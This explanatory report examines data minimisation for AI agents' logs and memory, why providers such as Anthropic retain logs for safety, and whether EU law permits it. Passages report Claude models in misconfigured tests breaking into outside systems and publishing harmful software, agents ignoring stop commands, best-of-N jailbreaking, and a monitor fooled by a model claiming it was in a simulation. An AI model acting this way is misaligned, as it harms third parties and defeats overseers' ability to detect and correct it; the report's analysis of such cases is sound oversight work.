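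The researchers, who work for the company behind the system, compared it with giving the model the whole record, using nine different models. The system was 14 percentage points more accurate, or about 7 after they left out some runs and a question that favoured it. The whole-record method gave the model 12.5 times as much of the record. In privacy tests, models with the whole record leaked information in 55% of runs, while the system leaked in one run out of 300.

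The gain in accuracy did not hold on an outside benchmark, where the system got 50% of the answerable questions right, compared with 56% for models with the full record. A revised version matched those models under one scoring method and trailed them under another.

Sending results therefore suits agents about as well as it suits cars, as long as the data are measurements. The fitness system has a catalogue of 15 measurements and eight calculations, and nobody could write a similar catalogue for a mailbox. Some tasks that involve text can still be reduced to narrow questions. In one of the AEPD's examples, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It can ask the organiser that one question instead of downloading the whole list.

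### Making text less precise

A company that needs only a car's rough location can round the car's position. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to rewrite what it sends to other services. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer centre, when the name of the city would be enough.

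Li and Xu gave 20 everyday tasks to three older models. Between 81% and 88% of the models' requests to outside services contained sensitive information that the service didn't need. When the researchers told the models to protect privacy, the share fell to 36% for the best model but only to 76% for the worst.

They then built software that checks each outgoing request and deletes, generalises, replaces or shortens unnecessary details. This cut their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and all the rewritten requests were still valid in form. But when the researchers ran 20 tasks to the end, only 16 produced an equivalent result. All four failures were map requests from which the software had removed the address. Travel tasks kept more personal data than the other kinds because booking a journey requires the traveller's name.

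In free text, deleting a detail may work better than blurring it. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) looked for the version of each chat message that revealed the fewest personal details without making the model's answer worse. Software then put the hidden details back into the answer. With GPT-5, they could delete 86% of the details and make another 9% vaguer, such as by changing "New York" to "a city in the U.S.", while only 6% had to stay unchanged.

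Other models that tried to guess the hidden details succeeded 3% to 8% of the time when the details were deleted, and 6% to 15% of the time when they were replaced with vaguer wording. This supports leaving the colleague's operation out of a log instead of recording that the colleague is "unavailable for medical reasons".

However, Zhou and colleagues found the best version of each message by trial and error. When they asked models directly which details mattered, the models usually kept too much, and they tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them. An agent in the middle of a task has no time to test dozens of versions. It also needs real details for some tasks, such as the passenger's name when it buys a train ticket, and a placeholder won't work there.

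### Off until a task needs it

A car should switch on location only when the driver starts a function that uses it. Similarly, an agent should access the mailbox, calendar or long-term memory only when a task requires it. The ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

Some of the people the ICO consulted want users to decide in advance what an agent may open, and to allow more as it proves reliable. Others want broad access from the start, because an agent with more information about its user can give more personal results. Broad access probably does make results more personal, but data minimisation still requires a reason for each kind of access.

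Agents do not reliably choose the less intrusive source on their own. In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 55 tasks. In one, the agent needed to know the user's arrival terminal to book a ride from the airport. It could ask the user, check a public flight page, or open the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details. Each source gave the same answer, but on average the agents opened a confidential source in 30% of runs. This rose to 45% when the user was unavailable.

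An instruction to protect privacy lowered the 30% by only about one percentage point. Labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered it by seven points, and the two together lowered it by 15. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on platforms with an incentive to collect more of the user's data. A basic agent that followed fixed rules did better than the models, and adding a checklist or a firewall reduced the difference only slightly.

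The default should therefore be a restriction in ordinary software, outside the model. In the fitness system, for example, code checks every query against a permission that covers one agent and one purpose. The AEPD makes a similar distinction for memory, and suggests that organisations should be able to turn off long-term memory, or let users do so, even for a single risky step. Telling the agent to ignore what it remembers would leave the information there.

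Permission requests also have drawbacks. A user who sees twenty a day may approve them all without reading them, and an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask.

### Separate memories with expiry dates

The CNIL lets a rental firm keep one database of car positions for several purposes, as long as each purpose has its own view and time limit. The AEPD recommends something similar for agent memory, which it divides into four levels:

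- what every agent in the organisation may need, such as the travel policy;
- what one activity needs, such as the steps for booking travel;
- what one case needs, such as the dates of a particular trip;
- what one user prefers within an activity, such as an aisle seat.

An organisation could instead put everything into one store and leave the agent to pick out what it needs. The AEPD doesn't require the finest possible division, but it explains what can go wrong when data isn't separated. An agent might take a password that an employee supplied for one purpose and use it to log in for another task. In a customer service system, a customer might trick the agent into revealing stored details of someone else's complaint. Separation also makes deletion easier, because the organisation can erase everything about a trip once it is over.

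CIANum proposes that each agent have its own isolated memory of limited size, where entries expire or give way to newer ones. Europe's emergency call system already handles a car's old positions this way. Expiry would help in a case CIANum describes, where a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent but can't tell whether the agent still remembers its contents. The user would at least know the memory won't last forever. CIANum also suggests comparing the agents' memories to make sure they agree, which is hard to do while keeping them isolated.

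### Logs that trace without copying

Logs are harder to limit than memory because they are useful for showing what happened. If a log shows which step sent a customer's file to the wrong address, an employer can also use it to see what each member of staff asked, when and how often. The AEPD warns about this kind of hyper-surveillance.

The AEPD recommends collecting only what is essential for tracing and security, replacing users' names with codes, and setting an expiry period for each category of data in each component. When the agent has to prove to another service that it may act for a user, it can use a one-time token so that the service can't build up a profile of the user.

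Minimisation also applies to each step. When an agent answers an email, the step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message doesn't need to analyse the text. A filter between the steps, perhaps a small language model, can remove data the next step doesn't need.

The AEPD's most useful suggestion is that when several departments share a language model, the model's own log should record little more than the source and type of each request. The text goes into a separate log for each activity, with its own rules on access and deletion. The travel desk can then delete its log after a few months even if payroll has to keep its log for years, and nobody can read both departments' text by opening the model's log. If an outside company supplies the model, the organisation needs something like zero data retention from that company for this to work.

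CIANum also wants users to be able to trace everything an agent did. For each task, users should see which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and what those agents and services exchanged and when. This would help a user find out why an agent wrote to the wrong person, but it requires recording every step.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a log can record a step without copying the text. For example, it can show that the agent opened the client's invitation at 10:02 and sent a date to the hotel at 10:04. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that logs designed for debugging often leave out what a user needs in a dispute. A booking log may include the request to the booking service but not whether the traveller saw the final fare or the cancellation terms. Keeping more of everything wouldn't fix this and would expose private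 records to people who don't need them.

Some evidence suggests that tracing can survive the removal of names. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part of a conversation. Replacing names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders made almost no difference in seven of nine test setups and a small difference in the other two. But knowing which agent wrote a sentence is only the first step in finding out whether the agent did the right thing.

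### A train and a hotel

An employee asks an agent to book a train and a hotel for a client meeting, using details from the employee's mailbox. The agent finds the client's invitation and a colleague's message about an operation. If the employer closes travel complaints and expense claims 60 days after a trip, the log has to keep the evidence for them until then. The AEPD and CIANum recommend expiry periods without giving figures, so the periods below are only illustrative.

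| Log field | Decision | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee's request | Keep for a stated time | The full text, until 60 days after the trip |
| Mailbox search | Reduce | The search terms and number of results, for 7 days |
| The client's invitation | Reduce | The date, the place and a reference to the original email, until 60 days after the trip |
| The colleague's message | Drop | Nothing |
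| Trains and hotels compared | Reduce | The options the agent showed the employee, with prices, until 60 days after the trip |
| Traveller's name and date of birth | Keep on the device | A note of which companies received them, until 60 days after the trip |
| Card number | Keep on the device | The last four digits, until 60 days after the trip |
| Hotel login | Keep on the device | Nothing; the session ends with the task |
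| Screenshots | Drop, unless a step fails | Screenshots of the failed step, for 7 days |
| Approval of the payment | Keep for a stated time | The time, amount and cancellation terms shown, until 60 days after the trip |
| Booking numbers and final price | Keep for a stated time | Until 60 days after the trip; invoices go to the accounts department |
| Timings and error codes | Keep for a stated time | 30 days, without any message text |
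| Seat preference | Keep for a stated time, if the employee agrees | An entry in the agent's memory, until a year passes without use |

The screenshots are saved like a crash recorder's files, only when something goes wrong. This works for failures that the software detects, such as a payment page that doesn't load, but not when the agent books the wrong hotel without triggering an error.

Reducing the invitation to a date and the email's location is the riskiest choice, because the log then contains only the agent's reading of the email. If the agent misread "next Friday", someone can check the logged date against the original. But if the employee has since deleted the email, nobody can tell whether the agent or the client made the mistake. Keeping the one sentence with the date in it would be a reasonable compromise.

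The colleague's message is easier to handle because the booking doesn't depend on it. If it did, for example because the agent cancelled a second room, the log could record that one person was travelling and leave out the reason. Either way, the model has already read the message. A search limited to emails from the client might have kept it out of the task.

Three of the decisions rely on the user's device. If the browser runs in the cloud, the card number and login may still pass through the provider's servers, and the user would have to trust the provider not to record them. In cars, limits that depended on a company's promise have failed more often than limits on what data left the vehicle.

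### Requests without a clear end

The booking was a fairly easy case because it had a clear purpose and an end date. Other requests are more open-ended, such as asking an agent to keep on top of an inbox or help someone get fit. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "semantic boundary problem" for the difficulty of working out what data a request in ordinary language requires.

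A car maker can decide what a function is for before it sells the car, but an agent's provider has to write its data policy before it knows what users will ask. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define their purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. "Assisting the user" would then limit a provider as little as "improving safety" limits a car maker.

A better approach is to treat each request as a separate purpose, end access when the task ends, and delete the log soon afterwards. For a standing instruction such as watching an inbox, the provider could keep only the last 30 days of logs and overwrite the rest, much as a car overwrites its old positions. This limits how much the log contains, but it doesn't settle whether the agent needed to read a particular email.

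Agents may also start using data for a new purpose themselves. The ICO warns that future systems could seek out new personal information, or reuse information collected for a different purpose, in ways their developers did not anticipate. General Motors decided to sell driving data, and it could be held to account under the law for not assessing that decision. If an agent reuses a medical email while planning a trip, there may have been no decision that anyone could assess beforehand. The organisation is still responsible, but its main protection is to limit in advance which tools and files the agent can access.

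### Free text and other people

An email can contain anything, so an engineer can't set one rule for every entry in a field called "message". Even a narrower name can mislead, because an appointment's "location" may reveal health information if it is a cancer centre.

Software that looks for sensitive details still misses many of them. The basic version of Li and Xu's software recognised only 44% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a language tool raised this to 74%. Sometimes the task also requires the sensitive detail. A user who wants directions to a clinic has to give the map service the clinic's address, and no filter can hide it without making the directions useless.

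The vehicle rules also give many choices to the driver, but the client and the colleague have no such choices with an agent. A setting that keeps the mailbox closed to the agent by default doesn't protect them once the user has opened it. They may not know that an agent read their messages, which the ICO calls "invisible processing".

The AEPD says organisations must design memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights, including seeing their data and having it erased. But to use these rights, the colleague would first have to suspect that the log mentions the operation. The employer would then have to search free text for every reference to it, including ones that don't name the colleague. Replacing names with codes protects the colleague from casual readers but makes this search harder.

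People in the colleague's position therefore depend mostly on measures that nobody has to request. The agent should search narrowly enough to avoid opening the message, and if it does open the message, the log should omit the text. If the text is logged anyway, a short expiry period limits how long it stays there.

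## Why do AI providers keep logs for safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that monitoring systems can detect some kinds of harm only by comparing requests made days or weeks apart. A provider may also need old logs as evidence. Deleting a booking log 60 days after the trip protects the colleague whose message the agent opened, but the log will be gone if the provider learns on day 61 that a thief had been using the account.

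### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data storage for use of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic has since extended the requirement to four newer versions, according to its *Covered Models*.

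The rule affected organisations with zero data retention. It changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. A bank with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older Claude models, but had to accept storage when its staff used the new ones, even through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." Under zero data retention, automated systems can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones.

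By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. Automated systems scan them, and if a conversation is flagged as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it. A tamper-proof log records every access, much as the CNIL recommends for car location data. Anthropic gives flagging only as an example of what can lead to human review and doesn't list the other reasons.

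Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years.

Anthropic says it didn't introduce the rule to obtain training data and has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic predicted that the decision would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success". A company that adopts a rule despite expecting it to hurt business probably believes the safety argument, though it may be wrong about how much the rule helps.

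### What customers objected to

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally accepted that stored logs could improve security, but many found it difficult to use a model that required them. A company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its customers, update contracts and check how the firm stores and audits the data. Some customers also doubted that Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards.

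Human review was a particular problem for regulated industries. Suppose a lawyer asks the model to summarise a client's account of a computer break-in. A safety system might flag the text because it describes hacking, and a reviewer at Anthropic might then read a legally privileged document. Banks face similar restrictions on unpublished financial information, and drug companies face them on safety reports. Customers in these industries wanted their own trained staff to investigate any alert.

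OpenAI made much the same criticism when it announced a rival system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It said that storage requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Anthropic's new models because storing the data would breach the GDPR and other privacy rules. That claim is too broad, since the GDPR has no general ban on a provider storing a customer's data. It is less clear whether the GDPR allows a provider to keep every user's logs for safety.

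In September 2026, Anthropic announced that customers would be able to keep the logs in their own cloud storage, and offered eligible customers zero data retention in the meantime. CX Today's headline overstates the change, because thirty-day retention remains the default for these models and, as The Stack points out, the new system still needs stored logs. Anthropic still maintains that someone has to keep the logs, even if that is the customer.

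### Misuse spread over many requests

Logs can help AI providers detect misuse such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request that the model should refuse, hoping that one will work. Each refusal may look unremarkable when checked separately, but a log lets the provider see that the same person made all the attempts.

In harder cases, no single request is forbidden. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together, these questions may suggest that the person is preparing an attack, but the company's own system administrator might also ask them. The pattern is therefore weak evidence, though enough to justify a closer look.

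Providers have found large operations of this kind. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used its models to carry out attacks with little human involvement. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that this method has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations and saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could continue where the last had stopped. Another attacker tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

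Anthropic probably could not have reconstructed these campaigns from single requests. But it doesn't say in its report how old the records were, or which cases it would have missed if it had deleted the records sooner. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the 30-day rule doesn't cover. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model without permission.

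The report therefore shows that Anthropic can find linked misuse, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needed the June rule to do so. Few cases involved the newest models, which might mean that their safeguards work, that attackers had less chance to use those models, or that Anthropic missed some misuse.

Some attacks also happen too fast for stored logs to prevent them. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. An investigator could use the log afterwards to identify victims, but only a check that ran during the attack could have stopped it.

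### Stolen credentials

A customer's software identifies itself to a model provider with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Someone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the activity appears to come from the customer. Honest customers therefore have their own reason to want monitoring.

In the cases Anthropic describes, criminals stole keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate case, a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners.

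To notice a theft like this, a provider needs to know how the customer normally behaves. If a travel agency's key has been used for hotel searches during office hours for months, a sudden burst of programming work at three in the morning looks suspicious. With a record of the past 30 days, an investigator could also see when the change began and which organisations the thief had attacked since.

A provider can make much of this comparison without the text of customers' messages. It could keep daily totals, times, network addresses and the names of the features the customer used, and delete the prompts. The text becomes more important when a thief imitates the customer's normal pattern, as the politically motivated hacker tried to do. Credential theft is therefore a good reason to keep some record of activity, but a weaker one for keeping every customer's conversations in full.

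### Agents that act against their instructions

Logs can also reveal faults in the agent itself. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. To recognise this, a monitor needs the instruction and a record of what the agent did next, but the log of that one task may be enough.

The best evidence that old records can help comes from Anthropic's own tests. On 23 July 2026, the company began to review transcripts of cybersecurity exercises in which its models were meant to attack practice targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some of them connected. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day and reported three incidents a week later. The earliest incidents then known dated from April, about three months before the review.

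The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that should have been included. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found in them a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

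In all four incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In the one that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library used by programmers, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic needed the transcripts to discover the January incident seven months later and to notify the people affected.

This is strong evidence for keeping test records, but weaker evidence for keeping customers' logs. The tests ran on separate systems with no access to customer data, so keeping the transcripts did much less harm to privacy. A 30-day limit would have erased the January and April records before anyone looked for them. If late discoveries like these justified storing customers' conversations, they would justify storing them for most of a year.

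### Why nothing like a crash starts the record

A crash recorder can discard almost everything because a crash triggers it to save the relevant data, but an AI agent's log often has no such trigger. A company may discover a break-in three weeks after the attacker asked an agent for help, and the requests may have looked like ordinary system administration at the time. The discovery that makes them important happens outside the provider's systems, after a short retention period would have ended.

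A provider might save the surrounding log when an agent ignores a command to stop, tries to open a forbidden file or makes a payment without approval. These triggers would cover failures that engineers have already thought of, with little effect on anyone else. They wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where nobody had noticed the connection to the internet.

### Illustration: 40 requests in 60 days

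Suppose an attacker makes 40 linked requests over 60 days, one every day and a half. The provider receives an alert when its log contains 15 requests that fit the pattern.

Once the campaign is under way, a 30-day log contains 20 of the requests, enough to trigger the alarm, while a seven-day log contains only about five and never triggers it. With the 30-day log, the alarm sounds about three weeks into the campaign, when the attacker still has 25 requests to make.

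The example shows why a longer window can help, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right length, since a 23-day window would also catch this attacker. If the attacker knew about the rule and spread the same requests over 120 days, a 30-day log would contain only ten of them, too few to trigger the alarm, though the campaign would take twice as long.

The provider also has to recognise that the requests come from the same attacker. If the attacker uses eight accounts and makes five requests from each, no single account reaches 15. Linking the accounts might require payment details or network addresses, so detection can require more kinds of personal data as well as longer storage.

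A less intrusive design would delete the text after seven days and keep a running count of each account's suspicious requests. The count would still reach 15, as it does with the longer log. But this works only if the system can recognize a suspicious request when it arrives, and the argument for storage is strongest for requests that look harmless until a later one changes their meaning.

A longer window also makes false alarms more likely. For example, a security professional who makes four similar requests a week for legitimate work would have four in a seven-day log but about 17 in a 30-day log, enough to trigger the same alarm that caught the attacker.

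### Illustration: 100 abusers among a million accounts

False alarms matter because almost all users are innocent. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to people misusing the service, and that the monitoring system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That accuracy would be impressive for software that interprets free text, but the system would still flag about 1,000 innocent users along with 99 who are misusing the service.

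It correctly flags 99 accounts, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 flagged accounts belong to abusers.

The system is still useful because it narrows the search. About one in 11 flagged accounts belongs to an abuser, compared with one in 10,000 of all accounts. But a flag alone is poor evidence against any particular user, and reviewers may have to open the records of 1,000 innocent people to clear them.

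Published figures don't show how often real systems make this mistake. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed 398,000 of the more recent bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. That is more than one in ten of the appeals but about 0.4% of the bans.

The true error rate could be higher or lower than either percentage. Someone who opened thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user might move to another provider instead. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to serious misuse, such as use from a country it doesn't serve. Even so, with 42,000 reversals in six months, mistaken enforcement isn't rare in absolute terms.

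More context can reduce these mistakes. OpenAI argues that seeing related interactions together helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse. For example, an earlier message might show that a company had hired the security professional to test its own network. A monitor can therefore use a longer log to clear some of the people whom that log made it suspect, provided that it looks for innocent explanations as well as warning signs.

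### How much the monitoring misses

Storing logs doesn't prevent misuse if the monitoring isn't running. Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so anyone looking for suspicious exchanges afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

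The case partly supports storing transcripts, since they were Anthropic's only way to check what the filters had missed. But it also shows that a company can hold a vast amount of text for most of a year without noticing that a safeguard isn't working.

The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection about the misconfigured tests in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's risk report relies partly on the argument that monitoring transcripts would reveal serious misbehaviour by its models, but the company noticed the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring Anthropic had at the time, although the company has since added more.

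Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that can block an agent while it works caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that this led the monitor to rule out real harm. The log already contained plenty of evidence that the harm was real, so keeping it longer wouldn't have helped.

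In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low, up from "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misaligned models are ones that act in seriously objectionable ways their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

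The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their relatively brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their doubts are about detecting misaligned models, so they weaken the case for using logs to check agents more than the case for using them to catch human attackers.

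The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The institute also considers it increasingly important to be able to investigate incidents afterward, which requires some record of what the agent did.

Weak monitoring can even be an argument for keeping logs longer, because a better monitor may later find what the current one missed. Anthropic's second search of the January transcripts found what earlier monitoring had missed. But by the same reasoning, a provider would never delete customers' conversations, since it can always expect a better monitor next year.

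## Does EU law allow logs of all users to be kept for safety?

Under EU law, an AI provider that keeps conversations needs a specific purpose, a legal ground and a reason why keeping less would not work. Data on matters such as health also needs a separate exception. The possibility that a better monitor might one day find something in the conversations is not enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on test databases, advertising profiles and telephone records, but not yet on logs kept for AI safety. Its judgments suggest that a provider may keep some record of all its users for a short, fixed period, but they give much less support for keeping the full text of everyone's conversations.

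### Naming the purpose

Under the CJEU's 2022 ruling in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*), a company must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly. A purpose such as "keeping our services safe" would give a regulator little to test. A provider could state that it compares each account's requests over 30 days to find preparations for cyberattacks. A regulator could then check whether a particular record serves that purpose and whether the provider deleted it after 30 days.

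GPT@EC, the European Commission's AI service for EU staff, shows that a safety purpose can be this specific. The EDPS, the authority that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also uses the service and has published a notice for its staff. The notice gives each purpose its own period:

| Purpose | Data | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting abusive or inappropriate use | Prompts, answers and scan results | Not stored for this purpose |
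| Security and audit | Log files, including encrypted chats and scan results | One year |
| Logging in | Authentication data | Six months |
| Billing and reporting | Amount of text sent and received, and the user's organisation | Two years |
| Letting users return to old chats | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them or has been inactive for more than six months |

A safety scanner checks prompts and answers as they pass through, without storing them. The Commission has switched off the cloud provider's own abuse monitoring, so no copy stays with the provider. But the audit log keeps the same chats for a year, so the scanner's lack of storage protects users less than it seems to. According to the EDPS, the chats are encrypted and nobody can read them, including system administrators. The EDPS also says that the Commission may use the log files to investigate security incidents. It is unclear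 whether investigators could then read the chats.

The scanner can't replace a 30-day log because it can't compare today's request with one from three weeks ago. GPT@EC also has an easier task than a public service because its users are staff who log in under their own names.

*Digi* also limits what a company may do with data it already has. In 2018, after a server failed, the Hungarian internet and television company Digi copied data on about a third of its private customers into a test database. It left the copy there for nearly 18 months, until an "ethical hacker" gained access to data on about 322,000 people and told the company. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

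The CJEU treated the copying as a further use of the data, which had to be compatible with the original purpose. The copying probably was compatible, because faults in the database could disrupt the service customers had paid for, and customers would expect Digi to fix them. But Digi had to delete the copy once it had finished this work. The CJEU considered it irrelevant that the company had forgotten to do so.

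By the same reasoning, an AI provider that copies conversations into a safety database is putting them to a further use. If it named safety monitoring as a purpose from the start, it doesn't need to pass the compatibility test. If it adds the purpose later, it has a good argument that checking for stolen customer keys is compatible, because customers would probably expect it. Searching old conversations for a kind of misuse unrelated to the service would be harder to defend.

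Unlike repairing a database, looking for misuse has no end point, but a provider can still set an end date for each record. For example, it can treat a conversation as no longer needed if nothing has flagged it after 30 days. Keeping records until better monitoring software is available doesn't set such a date.

### Legitimate interests

Consent is a poor legal basis for safety monitoring, since an attacker would refuse it. A private provider will more often rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The provider must then have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue that interest, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

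Recital 49, in the GDPR's preamble, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the use of data is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping the spread of malicious code. Monitoring for stolen keys fits the recital closely, but monitoring for paying customers who use an agent to attack another company fits less well, because the provider's own network may be secure. However, Article 6(1)(f) also covers the interests of third parties, so the provider can rely on the interests of the people its customer might attack.

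In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a dispute between Facebook's owner and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU accepted that network security could be a legitimate interest. But it told the German court to check whether Meta really needed data from outside Facebook for that purpose. It did not accept that a private company could, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to fight crime, since this was unrelated to its commercial activity. An AI provider should therefore justify its logs by the need to stop harm done through its own product. Collecting evidence that the police might want is a much weaker reason, as the CNIL also told car rental firms.

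Guidance on social media and other online platforms offers some support for keeping such logs. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms may search for illegal content on their own initiative. In a report on its consultation about that law, the EDPB (2026) notes that respondents welcomed its confirmation that legitimate interests may support such searches. The comparison is limited because platforms mostly search what people have posted for others, whereas an agent's log contains private work and other people's emails. It is also limited because many of the requests that worry AI providers are not illegal.

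In its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB expects very large platforms that identify systemic risks to need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them. A provider that stores millions of private conversations and searches them for suspicious patterns would almost certainly need one too.

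Article 21 of the GDPR also lets people object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A provider would have strong reason to refuse a suspected attacker who objects to monitoring, but it would find it harder to refuse a hospital worker who objects to the storage of a single conversation about a patient, if no system has flagged it.

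### A legal duty to keep logs

A provider wouldn't need to rely on its own interests to justify keeping the data if a law required it to. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation.

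Article 19 requires the provider to keep any of these logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Both articles allow other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, to set a different period.

These duties cover less than Anthropic's 30-day rule but require logs to be kept longer. They apply only to high-risk systems, which would not normally include an agent that books travel, and they require a record of events, not a full copy of every conversation. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 12 lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. This list is close to the fixed fields of a car's crash recorder. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk,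 so deleting its event log after 30 days would be too early.

The duties are not yet in force for most of these systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Adds Fines Beyond GDPR's Ceiling*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus, moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028. CIANum notes that the AI Act has no rules specific to agents, so the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does.

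The AI Act also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep track of serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks (Article 55). These duties are closer to the purposes Anthropic and OpenAI give for their monitoring. But Article 55 doesn't require them to keep users' conversations, and because it leaves the method open, it is a weak reason for choosing an intrusive one.

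Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, proposes that one detailed trace of each agent's actions could serve both laws, satisfying the AI Act's logging duties and helping a company answer people who ask what happened to their data. This would save work, but it could lead the company to keep everything for as long as the longest duty requires. To avoid that, the company would have to separate the fields and give each its own deletion date.

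In 2025 the European Commission and the EDPB announced joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together, but it is unclear how far that work has progressed. In *EU AI Act*, a comparison of the two laws last updated in October 2026, Fazlioglu (2026) still finds "tension and inconsistency" between them and expects further changes from the Digital Omnibus packages. For now, a company that has to keep an event log for six months must work out for itself how much personal data to put in it.

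### Whether less would do

A provider with a legitimate interest must still show that no less intrusive method would serve that interest as well, so it isn't entitled to all the data that might help.

The CJEU applied a similar limit to advertising in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. It ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains to target adverts without a time limit and without distinguishing between kinds of data. According to Hunton's *CJEU rules that principle of minimization limits the personal data*, the court considered it disproportionate to store users' data for this purpose for an unlimited period.

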